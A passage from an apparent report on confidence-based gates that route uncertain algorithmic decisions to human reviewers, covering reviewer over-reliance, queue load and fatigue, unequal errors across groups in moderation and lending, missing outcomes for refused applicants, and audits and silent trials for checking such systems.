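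The result depended on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One group of researchers used the same design for several tasks, each with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and the combination reached 69%, still below the AI. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

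The same team has since automated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search for experiments on generative AI, extract the results and pool them. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The human checks on the agents' work were also small.

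Neither average applies directly to a gate. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, whereas a gate sends some cases to the machine and others to people. Only three experiments fixed in advance which parts of a task went to people and which to the AI. Their average gain was 0.22 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of −0.42 to 0.87, so they don't establish whether this division helps or hurts. In the newer data, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

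The averages are more relevant to cases in the review band if the reviewer sees the model's verdict. The model is weakest on these cases, so people have their best chance of outperforming it there, though the wildlife pictures show that they won't necessarily do so.

### Oversight as a legal safeguard

Laws that require human involvement are based on the assumption that the human will catch mistakes. Green (2021) reviewed policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the required oversight. He argues that the policies make matters worse by lending legitimacy to flawed algorithms and letting vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm.

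Green proposes to shift the burden to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review this case through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. Green also commented on oversight at a private company, saying that the people who review Gmail account bans have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

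One reply is that oversight can work if agencies design it properly. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that agencies should check whether careful review is realistic under time pressure, test whether staff still notice the model's failures after long exposure to it, and keep monitoring for over-reliance after launch. Green also wants evidence that oversight works. The main difference is that he would withhold permission until that evidence exists.

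The experiments support Green's doubts about untested oversight. The doctors in the ChatGPT trial had authority, relevant training and access to other resources, so they would probably pass most legal tests of meaningful involvement, but they still followed planted errors. In the German breast screening study, however, radiologists used the software's alerts to find cancers without accepting every one. People can evidently use a model's output critically when the process gives them something specific to check.

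Human review also has purposes besides accuracy. Someone refused a loan can tell an underwriter that the file confuses him with his father, which the underwriter could not learn by rereading the file. This is a reason to let people contest decisions, but it gives little support to having an employee approve a model's output without speaking to anyone.

Green's remedy would be hard to apply to a bank or a platform, because neither puts its software to a public vote. A regulator could still ask them for the same evidence of how many of the model's errors their reviewers correct.

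### When the queue fills up

Reviewers also need time. Suppose one reviewer takes five minutes per case on average, and so can handle 12 an hour. Cases arrive at random, and some take longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the average wait before a review starts is the average review time multiplied by *load*/(1 − *load*), where load is the average number of cases arriving per hour divided by 12.

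| Load | Cases per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 9.6 | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 10.8 | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 11.4 | 95 minutes |
| 99% | 11.9 | over 8 hours |

Raising a reviewer's load from 80% to 95% adds fewer than two cases an hour but makes the wait almost five times as long. A busy hour creates a backlog, and a reviewer with little spare time clears it very slowly. At a load of 100% or more, the backlog grows without limit.

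Ten reviewers who share a queue keep people waiting much less, but the average wait still grows from about one minute at 80% to eight minutes at 95%.

A small change in the scores can cause such a jump. If the platform with the thousand posts has staff for 175 reviews, its 140 reviews put the load at 80%. The load reaches 95% if the review band grows from 14% to 16.6% of posts. Staff cuts like Meta's also raise the load unless the gate sends fewer cases.

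Since waiting raises the cost of review, the thresholds should depend on the length of the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best rule is to defer a case only if the expected cost of a machine error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting for other cases. If an error costs 50 and a review costs 1, a case with no queue is worth deferring when the chance of an error is above 2%. If there is a backlog and deferring the case adds 4 in waiting costs, the threshold rises to 10%.

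Saketos and colleagues also designed an algorithm for use when the reliability of a system's confidence scores is not yet known. The system gets feedback only on cases that a person reviews, so if it stops deferring cases in a range of scores too early, it may never get the data that would reveal the mistake. The algorithm therefore starts with pessimistic estimates of the model's accuracy. In tests on mathematical and medical questions, accounting for the queue greatly reduced costs when experts were overloaded and made no difference when they were not. However, the queue was simulated, and the experts in it were always right.

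*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) covers how to assign cases when each reviewer can take only a fixed share. The best rule gives each case to the reviewer with the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a penalty, which is larger for reviewers in greater demand. This keeps the best radiologist, for example, free for the cases where she makes the most difference. The tests used simulated agents, software and recorded human labels.

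### Tired reviewers

A reviewer's error rates can change within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a study of 197 radiologists at mammography workshops. They wrongly flagged 17% of healthy women in the early morning and 28% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks whether a reviewer's recent decisions were right and defers less to someone whose accuracy is falling. In classifying images, reading chest X-rays and detecting hate speech, it beat methods that assume a reviewer's accuracy is constant. The reviewers were simulated, though some were modeled on how real annotators' accuracy changed over a session. The system also needs prompt feedback on whether each decision was right, which a lender cannot provide.

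*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates tiredness from the number of cases a person has already reviewed. In its model, accuracy rises during a short warm-up and later falls. One example reviewer starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. The system saves difficult cases for people who are still fresh, and it also outperformed earlier methods. But these reviewers were simulated too, and the researchers assumed that people tire in roughly this pattern.

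So none of these four systems has been shown to help real reviewers. The decline in accuracy is real in at least some jobs, but a system that responds to it could have side effects that a simulation leaves out. For example, reviewers might slow down if they learn that working quickly brings them more cases.

### Which remedies work?

Operators often check reviewers by seeding the queue with test cases whose answers they already know. Easy test cases are not enough. Mou and colleagues found nine image annotators who passed the official attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their sessions. Test cases need to be as hard as the real ones, and some should show a wrong verdict from the model.

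An operator also needs many seeded bad cases to tell whether a reviewer's catch rate has fallen. Suppose a good reviewer catches 80% of bad cases, and the operator investigates anyone who catches 12 or fewer of 20 seeded ones. The operator would wrongly investigate a good reviewer about 3% of the time but miss a reviewer whose rate had fallen to 60% about 40% of the time.

Another remedy is to have reviewers record a judgment before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. In the loan experiment, however, having specialists give an estimate before seeing the model's signal made no systematic difference. Their main fault was trusting the model too little, so there was little over-reliance to reduce. Recording a first judgment also lets the operator count how often a reviewer abandons a correct answer for the model's wrong one. *Stuck on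 Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes this count as a more precise measure of the bias because it excludes cases the reviewer would have got wrong anyway.

Warnings can help as well. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, supplied by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. If the rating models share ChatGPT's mistake, the doctor sees a green light on a wrong answer, so the method may work less well on natural errors than on planted ones.

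Double review has the best record in practice, since many European breast screening programmes have relied on it for years. If two reviewers each miss 20% of bad cases independently and either can flag a case, together they miss only 4%. But if half of each reviewer's misses are cases that would fool anybody, the pair misses about 11%. The share of good cases wrongly flagged also rises from 10% to as much as 19%, unless a third person settles disagreements. Double review also doubles the work, so a team with a load of 80% would face 160%. Most operators have enough reviewers to use it only for a small part of the review band.

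The evidence on fatigue and queues supports limiting how many cases reviewers receive, but no experiment here has tested a limit on real reviewers. The operator must also decide what happens to cases above the limit. If they wait, the reviewer is less tired but the queue is longer. If the machine decides them, the operator should choose which ones by expected cost, or they will just be the cases that arrived late in the day. Keeping the load near 80% also means paying reviewers for the fifth of their time when they have nothing to read, and a manager looking for savings will notice that idle time long before anyone notices the errors it prevents.

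## Which people do the gate's errors fall on?

A gate can make a system more accurate on average but less accurate for some people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five collections of photographs, X-rays and text. Each collection has a clue that usually accompanies the right answer but can mislead the model when it doesn't. Average accuracy rose on all five as the gate withheld more low-confidence decisions. The table shows the results for the worst-served group, the one on which the model was least accurate without a gate.

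| Task | Misleading clue | Accuracy for the worst-served group as the gate became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs | The person's gender | Fell |
| Waterbird or landbird | The background | Rose, then fell |
| Fluid around the lung in chest X-rays | A support device, such as a chest tube | Rose, then fell |
| Toxic comments | A mention of Christianity | Sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
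| Whether one sentence follows from another | Negative words | Rose slowly |

Even on the last task, the worst-served group fell further behind. When the gate kept half the decisions, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for that group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst group.

### Errors the gate keeps

Suppose a platform moderates 900 posts in a common dialect and 100 in a dialect that was rare in the model's training data. These figures are invented:

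| | Common dialect | Rare dialect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Right without a gate | 810 (90%) | 60 (60%) | 870 (87%) |
| Decided automatically with a gate | 650 | 50 | 700 |
| Right among those | 630 (97%) | 24 (48%) | 654 (93%) |
| Sent to review | 250 (28%) | 50 (50%) | 300 (30%) |

In the common dialect, the model usually has low confidence when it is wrong, so 70 of its 90 errors go to review. In the rare dialect, it classifies friendly words as insults with high confidence, so only 14 of its 40 errors go to review. The rare dialect accounts for 10% of the posts but 26 of the 46 automatic errors. An operator that looked only at the last column would see accuracy improve from 87% to 93%.

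Jones and colleagues compared each gate with an imaginary one that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong decisions but chooses them at random, regardless of group. In the example, that gate would be right on 76% of the rare-dialect posts it kept. On all five real datasets, the actual gates did substantially worse than the imaginary ones for the worst-served group.

Total errors can fall even when accuracy among automatic decisions is lower. If the reviewers are always right, the gate reduces errors on the rare dialect from 40 to 26, a 35% drop, but it removes 78% of the errors on the common dialect. A rare-dialect post was four times as likely as a common-dialect post to get a wrong decision before the gate, and is about 12 times as likely after it.

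Jones and colleagues also worked out when a stricter gate helps a group. They score each decision by the model's confidence, with zero for a pure guess, and make the score positive if the decision is right and negative if it is wrong. Their result covers groups whose signed scores form a bell curve or one of many other symmetric shapes. For these groups, raising the threshold always increases accuracy if the model is right on more than half of the group's cases without a gate, and always reduces it if the model is right on fewer than half.

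For example, a bell curve centred half a standard deviation above zero means 69% of decisions are right. Keeping only decisions with confidence of at least one standard deviation raises that to 82%. If the centre is half a standard deviation below zero, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%.

This rule can fail when the curve is lopsided. Accuracy on the rare dialect starts above 50% and still falls, because so many of the errors have high confidence. The worst-served groups in the bird and X-ray tests also started above 50% and had lopsided curves.

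### Do newer tests agree?

*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) repeated the bird test with three models that match images to written descriptions. The gate used the margin between the two best matches and aimed to keep 80% of images. Coverage of the least-covered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the average. One model was wrong on 28.1% of the images kept from its worst-served group, compared with 22.7% for a gate that ignored groups.

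The result was weaker on a second collection, which shows 60 kinds of object in six settings. Coverage gaps were 6 to 10 points, and in the worst-served setting the gate did not clearly make more errors than a gate that ignored settings.

Sahoo and colleagues also tried a confidence score based only on the strength of the best match. On the bird photographs, this cut the coverage gaps to between 4 and 6 points, but errors among the images kept rose by about 2 points. On the second collection, errors in the worst-served setting rose by 5 to 7 points. An operator can always even out coverage by adding random noise to the scores, but this makes the gate worse at finding errors. For one of the three models on the second collection, the new score did no better than adding noise.

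Results on data about people are also mixed. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) tested a gate based on uncertainty on income predictions, and false negative rates differed by 40 percentage points between white men and Black women. A gate that also rejected predictions at high risk of unfairness reduced the largest gap between groups to 20 points. By contrast, in *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a system that predicts pupils' answers withheld 19% to 22% of its predictions whatever the pupil's gender. It withheld more for older pupils, probably because their mathematics questions were harder.

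Gates therefore do not always widen gaps. The risk is greatest where a misleading clue makes the model confidently wrong about a particular group.

### Who has to wait?

People can also lose out when their cases are sent to review more often. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that applicants from groups with little past data may wait longer, and that their decisions may depend more on which loan officer reads the file. They may also have to supply extra documents, as the newcomer with the 8% default estimate did.

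This can happen even when the scores are perfectly calibrated for every group. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have long credit files, 1,000 have thin ones, and 8% of each group would default. The long files let the model split the first group into 800 people with a 2% risk and 200 with a 32% risk, but the thin files only let it split the second into 600 with a 6% risk and 400 with an 11% risk. The lender in the earlier example reviews applicants between about 5% and 12%, so it decides every long-file application immediately and sends every thin-file application to an underwriter.

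Those reviews also make sound borrowers with thin files more likely to get a loan, though they have to wait for it. Without underwriters, the lender would refuse everyone above 9.1%, including 356 sound borrowers with thin files and 136 with long ones. An underwriter who wrongly flags 10% of sound borrowers would refuse only 92 with thin files.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit records of 50 million Americans to data on mortgages and personal characteristics. A widely used credit score was 7% to 9% worse, as measured by AUROC, at ranking minority and low-income mortgage applicants by their risk of default. To include rejected applicants, Blattner and Nelson checked whether those applicants defaulted on other loans, such as car loans.

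Training a separate model for each group barely narrowed the gap. Differences in the credit files, such as fewer loans or a shorter history, explained about half of it. In a simulation of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for everyone cut the gaps in approval rates by about half. A refusal can also prolong the problem, because someone who can't borrow can't add repayments to a thin credit file.

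### Languages and patients

In moderation, the evidence on language is less direct. The threshold that Brom and Weigang chose on English voice-assistant requests missed its target in most other languages, and a platform that sets its threshold on English posts runs the same risk. But Jev's confident answers remained reliable on the Indian English task, so a less common variety of a language does not always cause problems.

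In medicine, the misleading clue may be the treatment. Doctors often drain fluid from around the lung through a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then miss the fluid, with high confidence, in an untreated patient. In the X-ray test by Jones and colleagues, the worst-served group was patients with fluid but no support device. Their images made up 5,467 of the 112,100 used for training, about 5%.

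A hospital that used such a model to clear X-rays could send away the patients who most needed treatment, even as average accuracy rose. The test probably overstates the danger, because the researchers selected training images in which the device and the diagnosis agreed 90% of the time. Better evidence may take time because, according to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), existing benchmarks for medical images test either fairness between groups or the handover of cases to people, but not both.

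### A separate threshold for each group

Separate thresholds work best when a model ranks each group's cases well but gives one group scores that are too high or too low. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found such errors at an American online lender that automates its decisions. They studied 79,251 personal loans from 2019 and rebuilt the lender's risk model from the same data, which excluded race and gender. The rebuilt model overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers' risk.

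Adding race and gender to the model corrected both errors. It would also have raised approvals by 1.5 percentage points for women and lowered them by 3 points for Black applicants. Better calibration can therefore widen a gap in access to credit. (The lender had no record of race or gender, so the study relied on estimates based largely on names.)

Separate thresholds help less when the ranking is poor. A stricter threshold for the rare dialect might still let the confident errors through while sending more correct decisions to review. The platform could instead review every rare-dialect post. The 50 extra reviews would find 26 errors, a higher rate than the 70 errors found in 250 reviews of the common dialect. But everyone who writes in the rare dialect would have to wait for review.

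The trade-off is different for people with thin files, meaning little credit history. In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) used American credit records to simulate a lender. With a single threshold, the lender approved 91% of creditworthy people in better-off neighbourhoods and 85% in poorer ones. Lowering the required score for the poorer neighbourhoods closed the gap and reduced simulated profit by about 0.6%, assuming one default cancels the gain from four repaid loans.

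The lower requirement also gave loans to more people who would default, which harms both them and the lender. The size of that harm is unclear. Meursault and colleagues report that the share of all residents of poorer neighbourhoods who would get a loan and repay it rose by 9.6 percentage points. That is hard to reconcile with closing a gap of about six points among the creditworthy. The published version, *One threshold doesn't fit all* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2025), concludes that lenders would gain more from switching to machine learning than they would lose from the separate thresholds.

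Two other remedies change the model or its estimates. Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise the error on whichever group was doing worst, instead of the average error. Accuracy without a gate then became similar across groups, and a stricter gate raised the worst-served group's accuracy on all five datasets. This method requires each person's group label during training but not when the model makes a decision. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes that when a small subgroup has too little data, the model should draw on data from the broader groups that contain that subgroup before it withholds a decision.

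### Where the law restricts it

A platform can set a threshold for each language using only the language of the post. To set one for each race, a lender would need to know the applicant's race, which US law generally bars lenders from collecting for non-mortgage loans. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also prohibits discrimination based on race, sex and several other characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction. Neighbourhood thresholds are legally uncertain because location can be a close proxy for race.

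One possible route for lenders was to run special programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. But *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), tightened the conditions for programmes run by for-profit lenders. These lenders may no longer select participants by race, colour, national origin or sex, according to a summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Neighbourhood income is not on that list, so a programme based on it may still be possible.

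The same rule rejects disparate-impact claims under the Act, which challenge a neutral policy because it harms one group more than another. People in groups that a gate refuses or delays more often therefore have weaker grounds for complaint, although the Supreme Court allows such claims under the separate Fair Housing Act. In October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued to overturn the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

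Under the Equality Act 2010, a British law, a neutral rule can be indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that this could apply to the uncertainty threshold in systems that hide uncertain predictions from the human decision-maker. The operator would then have to show that the threshold was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A court would consider less discriminatory alternatives, such as recalibrating the model or showing the decision-maker the uncertain prediction with a warning.

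The paper also lists a separate threshold for each group among those alternatives. But a threshold that depends on race or sex treats people differently because of that characteristic, which could be *direct* discrimination, and the Act allows almost no justification for that.

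## How can an operator tell whether its gate works?

A court comparing those alternatives would want to know how often the gate is wrong about each group, but the operator may not know. A gate sends human reviewers the cases where the model is unsure, so reviewers are least likely to see the errors the model makes with high confidence.

In the example of the thousand posts, reviewers read 140 and correct 29 errors. The other 11 errors are among the 860 posts that nobody reads. Suppose a new slur appears, and the model gives 20 more harmful posts an estimate of 0.01. The missed cases rise from 8 to 28, but the reviewers still get the same 140 posts and correct the same 29 errors, so they have no way to notice the change.

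### What operators find out without looking

| | After the system acts | After it lets a case pass |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation | The user may appeal | Another user may report the post |
| Lending | Nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid | The borrower repays or defaults, over months or years |
| Triage | Further tests usually give the answer within weeks | The patient may come back, or another hospital may make the diagnosis months later |

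A platform that keeps removed posts can have someone reread them at any time, but a lender has no repayment record for a loan it refused.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes the same gap in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases him. The known outcomes are therefore not a random sample, and a model that does well on them may do badly on those who were detained.

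A lender's records can be consistent with a very wide range of default rates. Suppose it approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 18 of them default. The default rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 1.8%, if everyone it refused would have repaid, to 41.8%, if they would all have defaulted. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates similar ranges for the most severe losses and ranks the missing outcomes by how much each would narrow the range relative to its cost.

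Retraining may not help a model that wrongly refuses people. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only people with a certain characteristic, and all of them turn out well. The new training data then contain nothing that could correct its refusals of everyone else.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose a bank assigns applications to its loan officers at random. One officer approves 80 of every 100 and another approves 60. The bank takes the lenient officer's 80 loans, whose outcomes it knows, and removes the 20 that the model rates as riskiest. It can then compare the default rate on the remaining 60 with the strict officer's. But a gate that applies one threshold to everyone removes the variation this method needs, and the method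 gives no information about applicants whom even the lenient officer refused.

Some medical outcomes are missing for a similar reason. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients whose earlier care makes it impossible to know whether they would have recovered. For those patients, the researchers used experts' judgments of what would have happened.

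### Estimating what refused applicants would have done

Lenders call their version of this estimate *reject inference*. Few studies can check it, because most have no outcomes for refused applicants. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random. Of those loans, 66% went bad, meaning the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row. The figure for loans Monedo approved in the normal way was 39%.

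Monedo normally approved 20% to 40% of applicants. Together, these figures imply that 73% to 84% of the people it refused would have defaulted, so roughly one in five would have repaid, which Monedo could not have learned from its ordinary records.

Kozodoi and colleagues used the random sample to test several ways of including refused applicants in the training data. The last column gives the share of bad loans if the lender approves only the applicants the model rates safest, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

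| Treatment of refused applicants | AUROC | Bad loans among those rated safest |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Assume they would all default | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Selective self-labelling | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Parcelling sorts refused applicants into score bands and assigns each band an assumed default rate, usually higher than the rate among approved applicants with the same scores. Selective self-labelling, the researchers' own method, leaves out refused applicants who are very different from the approved ones, labels the rest with a simple model, and keeps only the labels with the most extreme scores. Even this method improved the results only modestly.

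Including refused applicants mattered more for testing a finished model than for training one. When the researchers tested a model only on approved applicants, its measured AUROC was typically wrong by 0.12. They reduced the typical error to 0.01 by adding refused applicants, drawing a random outcome for each based on an existing credit score, and averaging over many draws. Using assumed loan terms, they estimated that better testing could add up to 5.7 cents of profit per dollar lent, compared with 2.1 cents for better training.

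These methods still depend on assumptions about people whose outcomes nobody has seen. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines a German bank's data on 9,780 applications. The bank accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The paper's author, who co-wrote an earlier study that applied reject inference to the same data, now concludes that the data cannot identify the bias the method was meant to correct.

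Reject inference can also make a failing model appear to improve if the lender tracks only accuracy. In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) repeatedly retrained credit models using several reject inference methods. Accuracy rose while recall, here the share of defaulters that the model screened out, collapsed.

### Why appeals are a poor measure

Platforms do get some information about wrongful removals, from appeals. But the share of appeals that succeed depends on who appeals as well as on how many removals were wrong. Here are two invented platforms whose appeal reviewers never make a mistake:

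| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 500 (5%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 100 | 100 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 95 | 400 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 51% | 20% |
| Successful appeals as a share of removals | 1% | 1% |

Platform B makes four times as many mistakes as Platform A, but the share of its appeals that succeed is less than half as large. Successful appeals make up the same share of all removals on both platforms. A fifth of wronged users appeal on Platform A, but only a twentieth do on Platform B, perhaps because the appeal form is hard to find. In the EU, platforms reversed 30% of appealed decisions, a figure that is just as hard to interpret.

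Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises against using these reports to calculate how common a side effect is. A lack of reports is also weak evidence that a problem is absent, unless most affected people would have reported it. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where residents are asked about burglaries and report none, which is much more reassuring if 99% of them answered than if 10% did.

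Appeals still help the operator discover kinds of error, such as the repeated removal of a Colombian cartoon by Facebook's software. To measure how common errors are, the operator itself has to choose which cases to review.

### Random audits and the rule of three

In a random audit, the operator picks automated decisions at random and has people check them, preferably without seeing what the model decided. Meta already estimates its precision from samples of removed posts. To find the cases it missed, an operator also needs to sample those it let pass.

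The number of audits depends on how low an error rate the operator wants to demonstrate. Suppose the true error rate is *p* and auditors check *n* random cases. The probability that they find no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they do find none, the 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a result this good would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which is known as the *rule of three*. If an operator finds no errors in 300 cases, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no errors. The earlier figure of 6,000 patients for a risk of 1 in 2,000 comes from the same rule. The 3 becomes 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%.

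If the auditors find one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*. In Doku's experiment with hospital care pathways, the most confident band held about 90 encounters, with roughly one error. The observed accuracy was therefore about 99%, but the upper limit on the error rate is 5.2%. A hospital that used this band for 900 encounters a month would expect about 10 mistakes a month and could not rule out 46. Even with no errors in the 90, the limit would be 3.3%.

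A good system can easily fail such an audit. If the true error rate is 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, an audit of 3,000 cases has only a 22% chance of finding no errors. An operator that expects a few errors needs a larger sample. The operator should also fix the sample size in advance, because auditors who keep sampling until the result looks good will pass too many bad systems.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, recommends that when a study reports no harm, readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The first question also applies to auditors. If they notice only 80% of errors, they need 3,750 cases with no errors found, instead of 3,000, to put an upper limit of 0.1% on the error rate.

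At five minutes a case, 3,000 audits take 250 hours and give one limit for one band of scores. The same assurance for five bands in each of ten languages would take 150,000 audits, or about seven people working full-time for a year, and the platform would have to repeat the work when conditions changed. The number of audits needed hardly depends on how many decisions the operator makes, so the work is trivial for a company that removes millions of posts a day but prohibitive for a small clinic.

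### Auditing some bands more heavily

An operator can get more from its audits by dividing cases into groups, or strata, and sampling some more heavily. Suppose a platform lets 100,000 posts pass and can audit only 2,000 of them. Of the 100,000, 90,000 score below 0.01 and include 90 harmful posts, while the other 10,000 score between 0.01 and 0.05 and include 300.

If the operator draws 2,000 posts evenly from all 100,000, the auditors will find about eight harmful ones. If it draws 1,000 from each band, they will find about one in the lower band and 30 in the upper. Each audited post stands for 90 posts in the lower band and 10 in the upper, so the estimated total is 90 + 300, or 390. Without these weights, the operator would report 31 harmful posts in 2,000, a rate four times too high. The typical error in the weighted estimate is about 105 posts, compared with about 140 for the even sample.

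Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lower band, where finding zero or two harmful posts instead of one changes the total by 90. Auditing this band is the only check on the model's most confident decisions, though a manager may be tempted to stop because auditors will find almost nothing there.

Operators can also stratify audits by language or patient group, so that small groups get enough audits to estimate a separate error rate for each. The ethical drawback is that strangers read more of those people's posts or medical records, although nobody has complained about them. Auditors who find a mistake should have a way to correct it.

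### Lending to people the model would refuse

A lender can check whether its refusals were right only by lending to some of the applicants it would have refused. In tests with two machine-learning methods on three real datasets, Scarone and Baeza-Yates found that approving 2% to 5% of rejected applicants was enough to show how serious the problem was, at almost no cost.

The cost elsewhere depends on which applicants the lender approves. The lender in the earlier example loses an average of £390 on an applicant with a 0.15 probability of default, so 100 such loans would cost it £39,000. If 15 of those borrowers defaulted, the true default rate could still be anywhere from about 9% to 24%. At a probability of 0.10, just above its cut-off, 100 loans would cost only £6,000, and the lender would learn more about whether the cut-off is in the right place. Monedo's random sample was expensive because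 it produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of normal approvals would have.

First Macro Bank in the Philippines randomized its decisions on loan applicants with middling credit scores. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice* (Karlan and Zinman, 2011) describes how the bank's software scored applicants from 0 to 100, rejected those below 31 and approved those above 59. It randomly approved 60% of applicants scoring 31 to 45 and 85% of those scoring 46 to 59. The bank eventually wrote off 7.4% of the loans in the study. Because it knew each applicant's chance of approval, it could weight the results to represent everyone in the middle range, but it learned nothing about applicants below 31.

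The ethical problem is that a loan can harm a borrower who can't repay it. One to two years after the lottery, applicants selected for a loan scored slightly lower on an index of well-being than those rejected, though the evidence for a difference was weak. Neither the applicants nor the loan officers knew about the lottery. But *Expanding credit access using randomized supply decisions to estimate impacts* (2006), on a similar experiment with a South African lender, argues that more consumer credit can make borrowers better off. A lender that only adds approvals at least avoids refusing sound borrowers by chance, and it can keep the extra loans small.

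### Silent trials before launch

In a silent trial, the software scores live cases, but nobody who makes decisions sees the results. To test a gate this way, the operator records which route each case would have taken while people continue to decide every case. This is the operator's best chance to see confident errors, because people stop reading high-confidence cases once the gate is live. Doku recommends confirming on new cases before launch that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises, and the operator can use the trial data for this check.

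*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which ones have an obstruction that needs surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on test images held back from the original data, but 0.50, no better than chance, in a silent trial in 2020. With its threshold set to catch 90% of obstructions, the model flagged all 523 kidneys, of which 136 were obstructed.

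The new patients were younger, and the side on which obstructions occurred had changed, but adjusting for these differences barely helped. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs before the model read them raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The team then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on new patients, where the AUROC was about 0.91. The team needed the second trial because it had used the first to find the fix.

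A silent trial does not show how reviewers will behave once they receive only the difficult cases. The outcomes used to check the gate may also depend on human decisions. In the kidney study, an obstruction counted as real if the child eventually had surgery. A lender's silent trial has a larger gap because it can follow people the old process approved, including those the new gate would refuse, but not people the old process refused.

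*Transforming sepsis management* points out that silent trials also complicate informed consent, because the software may produce a useful warning that no clinician sees. A hospital can reduce this risk by keeping the trial short and deciding in advance what result would end it.

Hospitals have little guidance on any of this. A review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found huge variation in how researchers run silent trials and what they measure. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, few studies directly show how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models in routine use.

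### Following people up

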